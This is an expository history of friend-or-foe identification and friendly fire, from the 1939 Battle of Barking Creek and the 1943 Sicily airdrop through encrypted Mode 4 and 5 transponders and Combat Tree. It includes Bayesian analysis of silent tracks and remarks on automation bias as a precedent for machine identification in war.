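# Friend-or-foe identification and friendly fire as precedents for machine identification in war

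## How a detected object becomes a friend, an enemy or an unknown

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio question-and-answer system in which a correct reply marks the replier as friendly. Armed forces adopted it around the start of the Second World War because radar could detect aircraft at night, through cloud and far beyond eyesight, but a friendly bomber made much the same blip as a hostile one. IFF is part of a wider task called combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, well enough to decide whether to fire. Mistakes can lead to fratricide, or friendly fire, in which forces kill or wound their own side or allies with fire meant for the enemy. Mistakes can also result in civilian deaths or let an attacker through.

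Machines have done part of this work for more than eighty years, and investigators have examined many of the failures in detail. That record is useful to anyone asking how much of the work AI systems should take over from people.

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) reviewed past friendly-fire incidents for *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of its study of the subject, and found that very few resulted from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all the incidents, somebody deliberately fired at a target they had mistaken for an enemy. Explaining friendly fire therefore requires examining the series of judgements that led to the shot.

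### One contact, step by step

Suppose a ground radar receives an echo from something forty miles away and approaching. This is detection, and at this point the operator knows only that some energy came back.

If further echoes line up with the first, the system opens a track, its running record of one detected object, with a number, position, speed and assigned identity. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the manual for joint air defence, a detection becomes a track only after a computer or an operator has evaluated it, so judgement has already entered. (A new edition appeared in April 2023. It changed one word in the definition of combat identification, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.)

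Later steps will not reveal some tracking errors. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), another chapter of the congressional study, describes an airborne early-warning radar that follows an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy runway. Few people would dispute that such an aircraft is an enemy. But the radar may lose it behind a mountain, or stop seeing it as a separate object when it flies close to a friendly aircraft. When a distinct echo returns, it doesn't show which airfield the aircraft came from, so the original identification, though correct, may now be attached to the wrong aircraft.

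The system next classifies the track by assigning it a type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. On the ground, classification means working out whether the warm shape in a thermal sight is a rock or a vehicle, whether it has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a troop carrier, and who built it. A wrong type is serious because type often determines who may fire. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, individual missile units may engage ballistic missiles on their own authority, while permission to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. If a system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as happened in one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the decision falls to a crew with seconds to make it.

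Identifying an object's allegiance is separate from identifying its type. US doctrine recognises two broad ways to establish allegiance. Positive identification uses evidence from or about the object itself, such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or a position report over a secure radio. Procedural identification uses the object's behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed corridor, height and time counts as friendly, and one that does not may count as hostile unless something else identifies it. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) treats electronic methods as the fastest and most reliable, and holds that no single node should be the only channel for identification data, since its failure would leave everyone without that data.

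Procedure fails when a friendly pilot strays. It can also fail when defenders copy the identity of one aircraft to others that appear to be flying with it, a practice informally called "guilt by association". This usually gives the right answer, but a friendly fighter chasing an enemy can be mistaken for part of the enemy's formation.

Someone with the authority to do so then declares the track hostile, using criteria the commander has approved. This declaration does not by itself give permission to fire. A headquarters may hold "commit authority", which lets it order a fighter to intercept or a battery to aim, without holding "engagement authority", which lets it order fire. The extra steps give people more chances to catch a mistake, but also create more points where information can get lost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that participants on the same data network may not all see the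 same identity information about a track. A crew can sometimes stop an attack even after launch. "Cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles already in flight continue to their target, whereas "hold fire" requires the crew to stop those too, if the weapon allows it.

Correct information at any of these steps could have prevented most of the incidents that the Office of Technology Assessment studied. But each step tends to build on the previous one's output as if it were certain, so an officer who sees a hostile symbol on a screen usually doesn't see the earlier doubts about the echo, the track and the type.

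### Knowing the object, knowing the battle, knowing the rules

Besides identifying a particular object, a shooter also relies on situational awareness, which is general knowledge of where friendly and enemy units are and what they plan to do. A tank commander in a rear assembly area does not consider firing on the dozens of armed vehicles around him, even though he has not identified any of them individually, because he knows that everything nearby is friendly.

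Situational awareness and IFF can stand in for each other, which makes claims about either one hard to judge. Advocates of better situational awareness might say that it would prevent 75% of fratricide, and advocates of better IFF might make the same claim for IFF. Both could be right, because either improvement could prevent many of the same incidents. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a computer simulation of land combat in which there was no fratricide if forces had either perfect tactical knowledge or perfect IFF. Real versions of both are imperfect, and the simulation doesn't show how much fratricide they would prevent.

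Rules of engagement are orders stating when, and on what evidence, a force may fire. They add no information about the object, but they determine how a shooter must treat an object that remains unidentified. US air defenders work under one of three standing conditions. Under "weapons free" they may engage any target not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal condition, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. They may therefore fire on an unidentified track under the first condition, but under the other two only if it attacks or a superior orders the shot.

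### Systems that find friends and systems that find enemies

Cooperative identification uses signals or markings meant to identify the object, such as position reports, painted insignia or replies from a transponder, a radio that answers queries automatically. Non-cooperative identification works without these, from the object's own signature or behaviour, such as its shape, its radio emissions or the way its engines disturb a radar beam.

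Cooperative systems generally cost less per vehicle and work at longer range, because it is easier to get information from a target equipped to provide it. But they work well only when nearly every friendly platform in the area carries compatible equipment. *Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, criticised Army and Navy programmes that could together cost more than $4 billion. GAO said the systems could recognise only friends with matching equipment, and that the two services had not properly considered how to integrate them.

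A non-cooperative system can in principle establish that an object is an enemy, but in practice it usually identifies the type of object and leaves someone to infer which side it belongs to. That inference was fairly safe when NATO faced the Warsaw Pact, because each side used its own weapons. It was no longer safe in the Persian Gulf War of 1991, when Syria, a US ally, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and France, another ally, flew the same French-made aircraft as Iraq. An enemy who learns which features a system relies on can also try to hide or alter them.

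### What a missing reply means

A valid reply to a secure IFF query is positive evidence that the replier is a friend. A missing reply does not identify the object, which may be an enemy, an airliner or neutral aircraft that carries no military equipment, or a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) adds that jamming can stop a friend with working equipment from being recognised. Later systems introduced encryption, which makes a reply much harder to forge but does not help to explain a missing one. Encryption can also cause friends to go unrecognised, because their codes must be current.

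The name "identification friend or foe" is misleading because the equipment only sorts aircraft into friends and unknowns. Classifying an unknown as a foe requires other evidence or an assumption.

How safely an operator can assume that a silent aircraft is hostile depends on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that belong to a class, here hostile aircraft. Transponders do not measure this. In an illustrative case, 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile and 990 are friendly. None of the hostile aircraft reply, and 2% of the friendly ones, about 20, also fail to. The operator therefore sees about 30 silent tracks, of which only 10, roughly a third, are enemies. A silent aircraft is still more likely to be a friend, even though the equipment has recognised 98% of the friends and mistaken no enemy for a friend.

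Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(hostile | silent) = P(silent | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ [P(silent | hostile) × P(hostile) + P(silent | friend) × P(friend)]

= (1 × 0.01) ÷ (1 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.01 ÷ 0.0298 ≈ 0.34

Silence has done a good deal of work here. It has raised the probability of an enemy from 1% to 34%. But it started from a very low figure. Changing the base rate and the failure rate moves the result across almost the whole range:

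| Share of tracks that are hostile | 0.5% of friends fail to reply | 2% fail | 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 67% | 34% | 9% |
| 10% | 96% | 85% | 53% |
| 50% | over 99% | 98% | 91% |

*Probability that a silent track is hostile, if hostile aircraft never reply.*

A rough rule follows from the table. When enemies are scarce, a silent track is more likely to be a friend than an enemy if the failure rate among friends exceeds the enemy share of aircraft in the sky. For silence to be a 90% reliable sign of an enemy in the original example, only about one of the 990 friends could fail to answer. Civilian aircraft make silence less reliable. If 50 of the 990 were airliners with no military transponder, the silent group would grow to about 79 aircraft and the enemy share of that group would fall to 13%.

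*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* makes the same point in words: where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a failure to answer will probably not justify firing. The more completely one side controls the air, therefore, the less useful its own IFF is for identifying the few enemies left.

Asking again helps less than it would if failures struck at random each time, because a broken transponder is still broken ten seconds later. A different kind of evidence helps much more. Suppose a check on flight behaviour flags 90% of hostile aircraft and 5% of friendly ones, and that its errors are unrelated to transponder faults. Of the 30 silent tracks, it would flag nine enemies and about one friend, raising the probability that a flagged track is hostile to 90%. It would also miss one attacker.

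Systems that combine many sources must also find a way to represent evidence that only narrows the possibilities. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events*, a 2015 paper on the mathematics of combining evidence, works through a track for which much of the evidence supports a set of possibilities, such as "friend or neutral", without favouring any one of them. The evidence pointing only to a friend is 0.16, and all the evidence compatible with a friend is 0.73. For a hostile, the two figures are 0.02 and 0.26. Sharing the ambiguous evidence equally among the possibilities it allows gives a single probability of about 0.40 for friend. A screen that displayed only this figure would hide the fact that just 0.16 of it comes from evidence specific to a friend.

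Commanders can also change the base rate. One old method is the missile engagement zone, a strip of airspace that all friendly aircraft must stay out of, so that defenders can treat anything inside as hostile. The odds then favour firing, as long as friends do stay out. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft violated the US Army's air defence areas many times. Ground-based defenders still shot down no friendly aircraft, because Patriot batteries were on permanent weapons hold against them, but the defenders also contributed essentially nothing to defence against aircraft.

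### Two errors and one threshold

That episode is an extreme case of the trade-off between false hostiles and false friends in every identification system. A false hostile is a friendly, neutral or civilian object identified as an enemy, and a false friend is an enemy object identified as friendly. With the same evidence, requiring more proof before firing reduces deaths from false hostiles but lets more enemies through, and only better evidence can reduce both.

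How likely a track must be to be hostile before firing is justified depends on the harm each mistake would do. If *p* is the probability that a track is hostile, a simple calculation favors firing when *p* times the harm from letting an enemy through exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from hitting a friend. In the example of 30 silent tracks, shooting at all of them would destroy 10 enemies and about 20 friends, which is defensible only if an enemy who gets through does at least twice as much harm as the loss of a friendly aircraft.

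How defenders treat an unidentified aircraft depends on what they are protecting and what other defences they have. An aircraft carrier is a single target of enormous value, so the US Navy's wartime rule, as the Office of Technology Assessment describes it, is to assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly or at least not threatening. Fighters defending a large area with several layers of defence behind them can treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly, since the next layer may stop whatever they let pass. The two forces therefore need different identification equipment. Carrier defenders already treat unknowns as enemies, so they gain most from a reliable way to recognise friends. Another device for recognising friends would add little for the area defenders, who need a way to identify enemies.

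Commanders write these presumptions down, but frightened people adjust them on the spot. A tank crew that hesitates may die, and the greater the danger it perceives, the less proof it requires before firing. Data from US Army training exercises fit this account. Fratricide became less likely as engagement ranges shortened and targets became easier to recognise, but it rose sharply at very short range, in the confusion of close combat. Air defence gunners whom "hostile" aircraft had just attacked in training were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile too. This is partly reasonable, because attacks do come in clusters, but nobody had taught the gunners to do it, and the next aircraft may be a friendly one pursuing the attacker.

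Stricter identification rules can prevent more friendly fire, but past some point, before they prevented nearly all of it, they would lead to more deaths from enemy attacks than they avoided. Nobody has measured where that point lies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff openly accept that a commander facing many simultaneous attackers, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, may have to settle for less certain identification and a higher risk of friendly fire.

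Saturation of that kind is also the main argument for letting a machine assign identities by itself, as Patriot batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system can do. The same doctrine lists the risks as friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy. The usual safeguard is to keep an operator in place, but it is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available evidence. An operator with this bias may approve a hostile label even when a radio call or a flight path on the next screen contradicts it.

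How operators use an identification aid can greatly affect safety, even when the aid is good. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that an aid that is right 90% of the time is adequate as a final check in addition to eyesight and common sense, but disastrous as a replacement for them. An operator who stops looking at anything else is using the aid as a replacement, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

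## Radar without identity: the first systems and their failures, 1939 to 1945

On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war on Germany, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Spitfires attacked two RAF Hurricanes over eastern England and killed one of the Hurricane pilots, Montagu Hulton-Harrop. There was no German raid that morning. The RAF nicknamed it the Battle of Barking Creek, after a standing joke in the music halls about a place several miles from the shooting.

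The fighters belonged to the Dowding System, named after Hugh Dowding, the head of RAF Fighter Command. It linked coastal radar stations, ground observers and gun batteries by telephone to the commanders who sent up the fighters. The system could launch fighters within minutes, but the transponders that would have marked British aircraft on radar were badly behind schedule.

### Barking Creek: a raid made of British fighters

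Black (2020), in *The Battle of Barking Creek*, reconstructed the morning from squadron record books and recently released files. Black is an RAF veteran who was finishing a history degree, not an official historian, and the transcript of the court martial that followed has never surfaced. But the take-off times in the record books contradict the popular story that one over-eager station commander launched too many aircraft.

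At about 6.15 a.m. a searchlight battery on Mersea Island, in Essex, heard an aircraft overhead but could not see it through thick fog. Dowding said in 1954 that the aircraft had been a Dutch civilian aeroplane. The battery reported the sound to the headquarters of 11 Group, which defended the south-east, and the headquarters ordered fighters up to investigate. Twelve Hurricanes of 151 Squadron took off from North Weald, north-east of London, at 6.30.

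The radar station at Canewdon, near Southend, then detected the Hurricanes. Canewdon belonged to Chain Home, the line of early-warning stations facing out to sea. Its radio waves went out in all directions, so it relied on an electronic block to suppress echoes from inland, but the block had failed that morning. The radar measured distance by timing the echo, and the delay was the same for an aircraft twenty miles inland as for one twenty miles out to sea. The operators assumed that everything they saw was over the sea, and as the Hurricanes flew towards the coast, the distance shrank as it would for approaching bombers.

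Controllers responded by launching more fighters, which appeared on the radar as more raiders. Fourteen Hurricanes of 56 Squadron took off at 6.40 and twelve Spitfires of 74 Squadron at 6.45. In all, 116 aircraft took off and another 24 stood ready. The controllers thought the raid was growing, and each new plot seemed to confirm the last, although the same fault had produced them all.

An unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare says that staff spent fifteen minutes confirming that no British aircraft were in the area before they marked the plots hostile. The account gives no source for this check, and its timing conflicts with Black's because it has the radar plots starting before any fighter took off. If the check did take place, it shows how a sensible precaution can fail, since the staff would have been checking the wrong stretch of sea and correctly finding no British aircraft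 there.

The pilots of 74 Squadron therefore took off expecting to meet Germans. None had been in action and few had ever seen a German aircraft. Their flight commander, Adolph Malan, saw a group of aircraft ahead and ordered an attack. Two pilots, Vincent Byrne and John Freeborn, mistook a pair flying some way from the main group for escorting Messerschmitt fighters. The pair were Hulton-Harrop and Frank Rose, in reserve Hurricanes. Rose had fallen behind because he had to switch aircraft on the ground. On the way home Freeborn lined up to attack another aircraft, which he took for a German bomber, and a fellow pilot had to fly in front of him to stop him.

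Malan later said he had called off the first attack by radio once he recognised the Hurricanes, but nobody else in the squadron heard him. Black suggests that an early identification aid called pip-squeak may have blocked the call. Pip-squeak was a clockwork switch that made a fighter's radio transmit a tone for fourteen seconds in every minute so that ground stations could locate it. The pilot could not talk during those seconds. Black's explanation is plausible but unproven. Nobody knows whether Malan's aircraft carried the device, and even if it did, a call made at a random moment would have had only about a one in four chance of coinciding with the tone.

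The court martial concentrated on whether Byrne and Freeborn should have recognised a Hurricane, and heard evidence about the lectures they had attended on aircraft recognition. It acquitted both. The fault at Canewdon, which engineers were supposed to have fixed earlier that year, went unnoticed for another week. Hulton-Harrop would have survived if the two pilots had recognised his aircraft, but the controllers would still have been directing more than a hundred aircraft towards one another's radar echoes.

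### Making the aircraft answer

The first British transponder, IFF Mark I, was meant to identify friendly aircraft on the radar screen itself. It picked up the pulse from a Chain Home station, amplified it and sent it back on the same frequency, which lengthened the aircraft's blip on the operator's screen. The ground station needed no new equipment, and the reply appeared exactly where the echo did, so the operator knew which aircraft had answered. But the crew had to keep adjusting the amplification in flight, and the set worked correctly only about half the time. They also had to retune it by hand for each station that used a different frequency.

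Mark II, which reached RAF squadrons in numbers at the end of the Battle of Britain in late 1940, tuned itself mechanically through the frequencies of the radars then in use, so the aircraft's blip grew at intervals on each radar's display. But new radars kept entering service on new frequencies, and each new frequency required either a wider sweep, which left less time for each radar, or another version of the set. Engineers built several versions, and a crew could not be sure that theirs would answer the radars along its route.

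Frederic Williams, a British engineer, had proposed the solution as early as 1940, before the problem became acute. All transponders would listen and reply in one band reserved for identification, whatever frequency the radar used. Mark III, the standard Allied set from 1943, worked this way, at roughly 157 to 187 megahertz. A separate transmitter next to each radar, called an interrogator, sent the identification signal, and a receiver picked up the reply. Radar designers could now choose any frequency without making the transponders obsolete. A single standard also suited an alliance, since a transponder that replied only to its own country's radars was of little use over an ally's fleet.

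Mark III could also reply in different patterns, which served as simple codes, and could send a distress signal. Some fighter versions switched automatically to a second band for short periods, so a ground controller could pick out the fighter he was guiding to an interception.

In Mark I and Mark II, the reply appeared as an enlarged echo. In Mark III, which used a separate band, the reply and the echo arrived through different equipment, and the operator had to match them. *General IFF Principles*, a training text from the years when Mark III was the universal system, lists "faulty identification" from the wide beam of the interrogator among the system's limitations. A beam 30 degrees wide, for example, is more than ten miles across at a distance of twenty miles. If a friend and an enemy are both inside the beam at the same range, the friend's reply appears beside the enemy's echo, and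 the operator may pass the enemy as a friend. The text also warns of replies triggered through the antenna's weak side beams, which could make a friend seem to answer from every direction, and of codes that interference made hard to read.

Germany's first transponder, the FuG 25, answered the Würzburg radar, which directed guns. The FuG 25a, called *Erstling* ("firstborn"), replaced it from 1941 and answered the longer-range Freya radar. A coding unit in the aircraft gave the reply a set pattern, so a Freya operator could look for that pattern rather than just a stronger blip. The German set still worked only with particular radars, which mattered later in the war.

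All of this equipment served radar operators, but it did much less for a sailor or soldier aiming a gun by eye at night.

### Sicily, 11 July 1943

Two days into the Allied invasion of Sicily, General George Patton ordered about 2,000 American paratroopers to drop behind his own lines near Gela as reinforcements. They flew from Tunisia that evening in 144 transport aircraft. The pilots expected an easy trip because the last part of the route lay over friendly territory, but Allied guns fired on them for most of that stretch. Because of the gunfire and crashes, 23 aircraft never returned and 37 came back badly damaged, together more than 40% of the force.

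*Airborne Reinforcement*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, puts the paratroopers' casualties at 81 dead, 132 wounded and 16 missing. The troop carrier wing reported another 7 dead, 30 wounded and 53 missing of its own. Eight aircraft turned back with their paratroopers still aboard, and four of those men were dead. The survivors landed so far apart that by late the next afternoon only 555 men were present and fit for duty.

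Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the paratroopers' division, had foreseen the danger and spent weeks trying to prevent it. In June the navy refused to guarantee a safe corridor over the fleet. Ridgway then recommended that no airborne troops fly in after the first day without such a corridor. On 7 July the navy agreed to hold its fire if the aircraft kept to a set route with the last leg over land. Planners drew up a corridor two miles wide, to be flown at 1,000 feet. On the morning of the drop, Patton sent a top-priority message telling his commanders to warn their units, especially the anti-aircraft battalions. That afternoon Ridgway visited six gun crews to check and found that five had received the warning. An officer promised that a meeting later in the day would deal with the matter.

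A sample of six is too small to represent the whole beachhead, but word did not reach some troops. One artillery battalion reported afterwards that it had heard nothing about American paratroopers and had therefore assumed that the men coming down were hostile. The American naval commander said that he received the routing instructions only when his ships were at sea under radio silence and he could no longer object.

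The gunners had also been under attack since dawn, when enemy aircraft began raiding the beaches and ships. One bomb blew up an ammunition ship, and its burning hulk lit the anchorage for later raids. The heaviest attack began around 9.50 p.m. and lasted about an hour, and the bombers left just before the transports arrived. Almost every aircraft overhead that day had been an enemy. Within minutes almost every one was friendly, but the gunners could see nothing in the sky to tell them so.

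The leading flight dropped its paratroopers at 10.40 without trouble. The next flight was in sight of its final checkpoint when one machine gun opened fire, and nobody ever established whether that first shot came from land or sea. Within minutes, guns along the whole beachhead and on the ships offshore were also firing.

Most of the gunners who joined in had no new information about the aircraft. They saw others shooting and reasonably assumed that somebody had seen an enemy. Each crew that opened fire gave the next one the same reason to do so. Arthur Tedder, the Allied air commander, said, "AA firing at night is infectious and control almost impossible." Later groups of transports met heavier fire than earlier ones, and the last suffered the worst losses. This resembled the growing raid at Barking Creek, except that the false confirmation passed from person to person and did not depend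 on a radar fault.

The transports continuously flashed amber lights from their undersides, the agreed recognition signal, and flew low enough for a trained observer to identify their type, but this had almost no effect. The destroyer *Jeffers* reportedly held its fire because its gun crews had trained intensively in recognising aircraft. The crew of another ship, the *Beatty*, fired for five seconds at a transport that had already crashed in the sea, then realised it was American and sent a boat for the survivors. On the ground, a chaplain shouted the password at the Americans firing on him, and they fired harder. Different units apparently had different passwords.

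Senior officers disagreed about the cause. The troop carrier commander, Paul Williams, blamed poor coordination or a failure to pass orders down. Carl Spaatz, his superior, thought the worst mistake was not restricting the guns while the aircraft passed. Tedder called the plan itself unsound because it sent aircraft over thirty-five miles of active front. Admiral Andrew Cunningham defended the ships, arguing that at night they had to fire at any low aircraft that approached because too many ships would be lost if they waited. He blamed bad routing or bad navigation. The official history points out that Cunningham never explained why the firing went on so long. The investigating board produced only generalities.

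Tedder's and Spaatz's views have held up best, because they don't depend on every gunner getting a message and remembering it under attack. Allied commanders settled on two remedies. Airborne missions would stay further from convoys and massed guns, and orders would forbid friendly forces on the route to fire at any aircraft while the mission passed. In September General Mark Clark used the second remedy at Salerno, on the Italian mainland. He silenced every anti-aircraft gun in the area from 9 p.m. until further notice and sent officers round the batteries to make sure the crews understood. The reinforcements got through, but the order left the beachhead open to German bombers, a risk Clark judged worth taking for a few hours.

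### Stripes for Normandy

Silencing the guns was not practical for the Normandy landings of June 1944, because aircraft would be over the fleet and the beaches day after day. Planners also feared that thousands of transponders answering at once would swamp the identification system. Ground crews therefore painted broad alternating bands of white and black around the wings and rear fuselages of most of the aircraft taking part. The stripes let gunners identify friendly aircraft without an interrogator and without having to tell one type of aircraft from another.

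The stripes were still a form of cooperative identification and shared its weaknesses. They worked only if someone could see them, so they were of limited use at night and in cloud. The enemy could also copy them with paint, so commanders kept the scheme secret until the last days before the landings.

### Answering the enemy

Painted markings are visible only at close range, while a transponder's reply travels much further and reveals the range and direction of the aircraft that sent it. Both sides used such replies to guide aircraft. The US Navy text *IFF* describes aircraft using the Mark III band to interrogate radar beacons and home in on them, and German ground stations used replies from the FuG 25a to guide bombers at night in 1943 and 1944. But until encrypted systems arrived after the war, a transponder had no good way to identify who was interrogating it.

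British bomber crews were the first to be tracked through their own identification transponders. Many left the sets on over Germany because they believed the signals disrupted the radars that controlled searchlights, and German stations learned to trigger the sets and follow the replies. Allied sets carried a destructor, a charge meant to keep the equipment and its design secrets out of enemy hands after a crash, but it did not protect crews from being tracked in flight.

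The RAF built a device called Perfectos to find German night fighters through their own identification equipment. British fighters carried it over Germany, where it sent the signal that a German Freya radar would have sent, and the night fighter's FuG 25a transponder replied. The reply gave the British crew both direction and distance. An earlier British detector, Serrate, gave only direction, so its users needed their own radar for the final approach.

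German night-fighter losses rose sharply in late 1944, and the Germans soon suspected the transponder. Pilots received orders to leave it off until they neared their own airfields, where they needed it to keep German anti-aircraft gunners from shooting at them. Until then, German radar stations got no reply from their own fighters.

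## Encrypted transponders and recognition by signature, 1945 to 1991

In 1942, while Mark III was still new, the US Naval Research Laboratory began work on a transponder that would operate near 1 gigahertz, several times the frequency of the wartime sets. The laboratory finished it after the war, and military and civilian aircraft still use its two frequencies, receiving identification queries at 1030 megahertz and replying at 1090. Over the following decades, engineers encrypted part of this exchange to stop enemies from triggering a transponder or imitating its reply. They also found ways to recognise some aircraft that did not reply.

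### One query, one reply

Suppose a friendly aircraft is 60 kilometres from a radar. Once the radar has detected it, an interrogator whose antenna points in the same direction as the radar's sends a pair of short pulses at 1030 megahertz. They reach the aircraft about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. The gap between the pulses sets the kind of information requested, called the "mode".

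| Mode | Gap between query pulses | What the reply carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 microseconds | A two-digit mission code |
| 2 | 5 microseconds | A four-digit code for the military unit or aircraft |
| 3/A | 8 microseconds | A four-digit code that air traffic control assigns |
| C | 21 microseconds | Altitude |

Uses of the modes vary between services. According to RF Cafe, an electronics reference site, ships use Mode 1 to track aircraft and other ships, and aircraft use Mode 2 for controlled approaches to a carrier in bad weather.

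Many later interrogators send an extra pulse everywhere except where the antenna is pointing, to stop the antenna's weak side beams from triggering replies. If that pulse reaches the aircraft more strongly than the query, the transponder does not reply. In Mode 1, the gap between query pulses is too short for some sets to fit the extra pulse in.

The reply begins and ends with "framing" pulses 20.3 microseconds apart. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* gives the laboratory's explanation for this odd number. The engineers had wanted time slots of 3 microseconds, but their first batch of parts came out at 2.9, and they used those rather than wait for replacements. The original reply had six slots between the framing pulses. Each slot held either a pulse, meaning 1, or no pulse, meaning 0, which allowed 64 replies. Later sets had twelve slots and 4,096 possible replies, enough to show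 which aircraft was answering.

The transponder broadcasts its reply in all directions. The interrogator determines which aircraft replied from the direction of its own antenna and the time the reply took. This makes a transponder much simpler and cheaper than an interrogator, and many interceptors carried only the transponder. Others could identify such a fighter, but its pilot had to rely on a controller to identify other aircraft.

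Civil aviation adopted the same method. By 1953 the military had released the frequencies and formats for international civilian use, and military Mode 3 became civilian Mode A. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York, killing the 128 people aboard, and the accident sped up the adoption of transponders on civil aircraft. Transponders let controllers see a flight's code and altitude beside its radar echo, and pilots can declare an emergency by sending code 7700.

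Sharing the system meant that a reply in these modes no longer showed that an aircraft was friendly. The crew sets the code by hand, and nothing in the signal proves that they are entitled to use it. An airliner, a friendly bomber and an enemy with a suitable radio can all send the same four-digit code.

### What Mode 4 added

The US military started a programme in 1954 that developed an encrypted mode called Mode 4, part of a system called Mark XII. A Mode 4 query opens with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 more that carry an encrypted message. The transponder checks this message against a secret key that friendly forces share for a given period. If the message passes, the transponder sends three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. Otherwise, it does not respond.

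The check on the query addresses the weakness that exposed bombers and night fighters in the Second World War. The delay makes the reply harder to fake. An enemy who knew the format but guessed the delay at random would be right one time in 16. The chance of guessing correctly on four separate queries would be 1 in 65,536.

Encryption still left several ways for the system to fail. Crews set the keys mechanically from printed material, and a friend with the wrong key looked like a stranger. An enemy could record a genuine query and retransmit it while the key was still valid, or guess at valid queries in large numbers. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* puts the number of possible queries in the thousands and the possible rate of guessing at scores per second. At 50 guesses a second, an enemy would try 5,000 queries in less than two minutes. Military users also considered Mark XII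 easy to jam.

Overlapping replies were a problem even without an enemy. A Mode 3/A reply lasts a little over 20 microseconds. If two aircraft are in the same beam and their distances from the radar differ by less than about 3 kilometres, the second reply starts to arrive before the first ends, and the interrogator may read a mixture of the two. Replies to other radars nearby can also interfere. Mode 4 replies are shorter, but they can overlap too.

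The simplest way identification failed was that crews turned their sets off. Several pilots recalled switching off their Mark XII sets as soon as they entered enemy airspace over Vietnam, because they feared that a query from either side would reveal their position. German night-fighter crews had done the same in 1944. Better encryption reduces the danger, but it helps only if pilots trust it enough to leave their sets on.

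### From Mark XV to Mode 5

The planned replacement, Mark XV, would have changed its codes automatically, perhaps every second, so a recorded query would be out of date before anyone could reuse it. It would also have used "spread spectrum" signals, which distribute each pulse across a wide band of frequencies. A receiver with the spreading pattern can compress the signal back into a sharp pulse, but without the pattern the signal is hard to tell from noise. The US military needed at least 17,000 sets and could not afford one for every vehicle. The Pentagon cancelled Mark XV in December 1990.

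Mode 5, which came later, uses many of the same ideas. Its codes depend on the time, it spreads its signals across a wider band, and its transponders vary the timing of their replies so that replies from two aircraft are less likely to keep overlapping. A reply can identify the individual aircraft, and a second level of the system adds its position. Before a weapon is fired, an interrogator can also send a last-chance query that draws a reply even from a transponder the pilot has set to standby. The system still can't identify a friend whose transponder is broken or has the wrong key. The time-dependent codes also add a new kind of failure, because a friend whose clock has drifted too far will give the wrong answer.

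European Security & Defence (2022) describes Mode 5 as closely related to Mode S, a civilian protocol that grew out of a US committee set up in 1968 to deal with crowded skies. Mode S had to work with existing ground equipment, and the military faced a similar constraint. Industry had produced more than 40,000 Mark XII sets, and about 25,000 were still in use in 1993. A new transponder is of little use until nearby interrogators can read its replies, so old and new modes have to operate side by side for years. By the mid-2000s the US Army, Navy and Air Force had each started a programme to buy Mode 5 equipment, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The office treats the equipment as one component of combat identification, to be combined with methods that can also identify neutrals and enemies.

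### Reading the enemy's transponder

North Vietnam's MiG fighters carried Soviet transponders, and American engineers learned to read their signals. Late in the Vietnam War, the US Air Force installed equipment called Combat Tree in some of its F-4D Phantom fighters. It could pick up the replies that a MiG sent to its own ground radars, or transmit the Soviet query itself to trigger a reply. Either way, the crew could identify a distant radar echo as a MiG before they could see the aircraft. The British had used Perfectos against German night fighters in the same way.

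On 10 May 1972, four Phantoms met four MiG-21s head-on. Combat Tree showed that the approaching aircraft were MiGs, so the leading crews fired radar-guided missiles before they could see their targets. The Phantoms shot down three of the four MiGs. Other MiGs that the Americans had not noticed then shot down the lead Phantom.

Combat Tree gave crews positive evidence that an aircraft was an enemy, which friendly IFF could not do. A MiG that answered a Soviet IFF query over North Vietnam was almost certainly hostile. But the method worked only while the enemy left his transponders on and his codes readable, and he could change either once he suspected what was happening.

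It did not solve the general problem. Ten years later, GAO found in *Critical Considerations in Developing Improved Capability To Identify Aircraft* (1982) that US fighters often still had to fly within sight of a target to identify it, so they could not make full use of missiles with a much longer range.

### Arab air defences in 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel under cover of roughly 200 missile batteries and thousands of guns. In *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence, Werrell estimates that Arab forces shot down 45 to 60 of their own aircraft, about 10 to 12% of all Arab aircraft losses. Syrian missiles destroyed 20 Iraqi MiGs on 8 October, and Egyptian SA-6 missiles may have downed 40 Egyptian aircraft during the war. On these figures, Arab missiles destroyed more Arab than Israeli aircraft.

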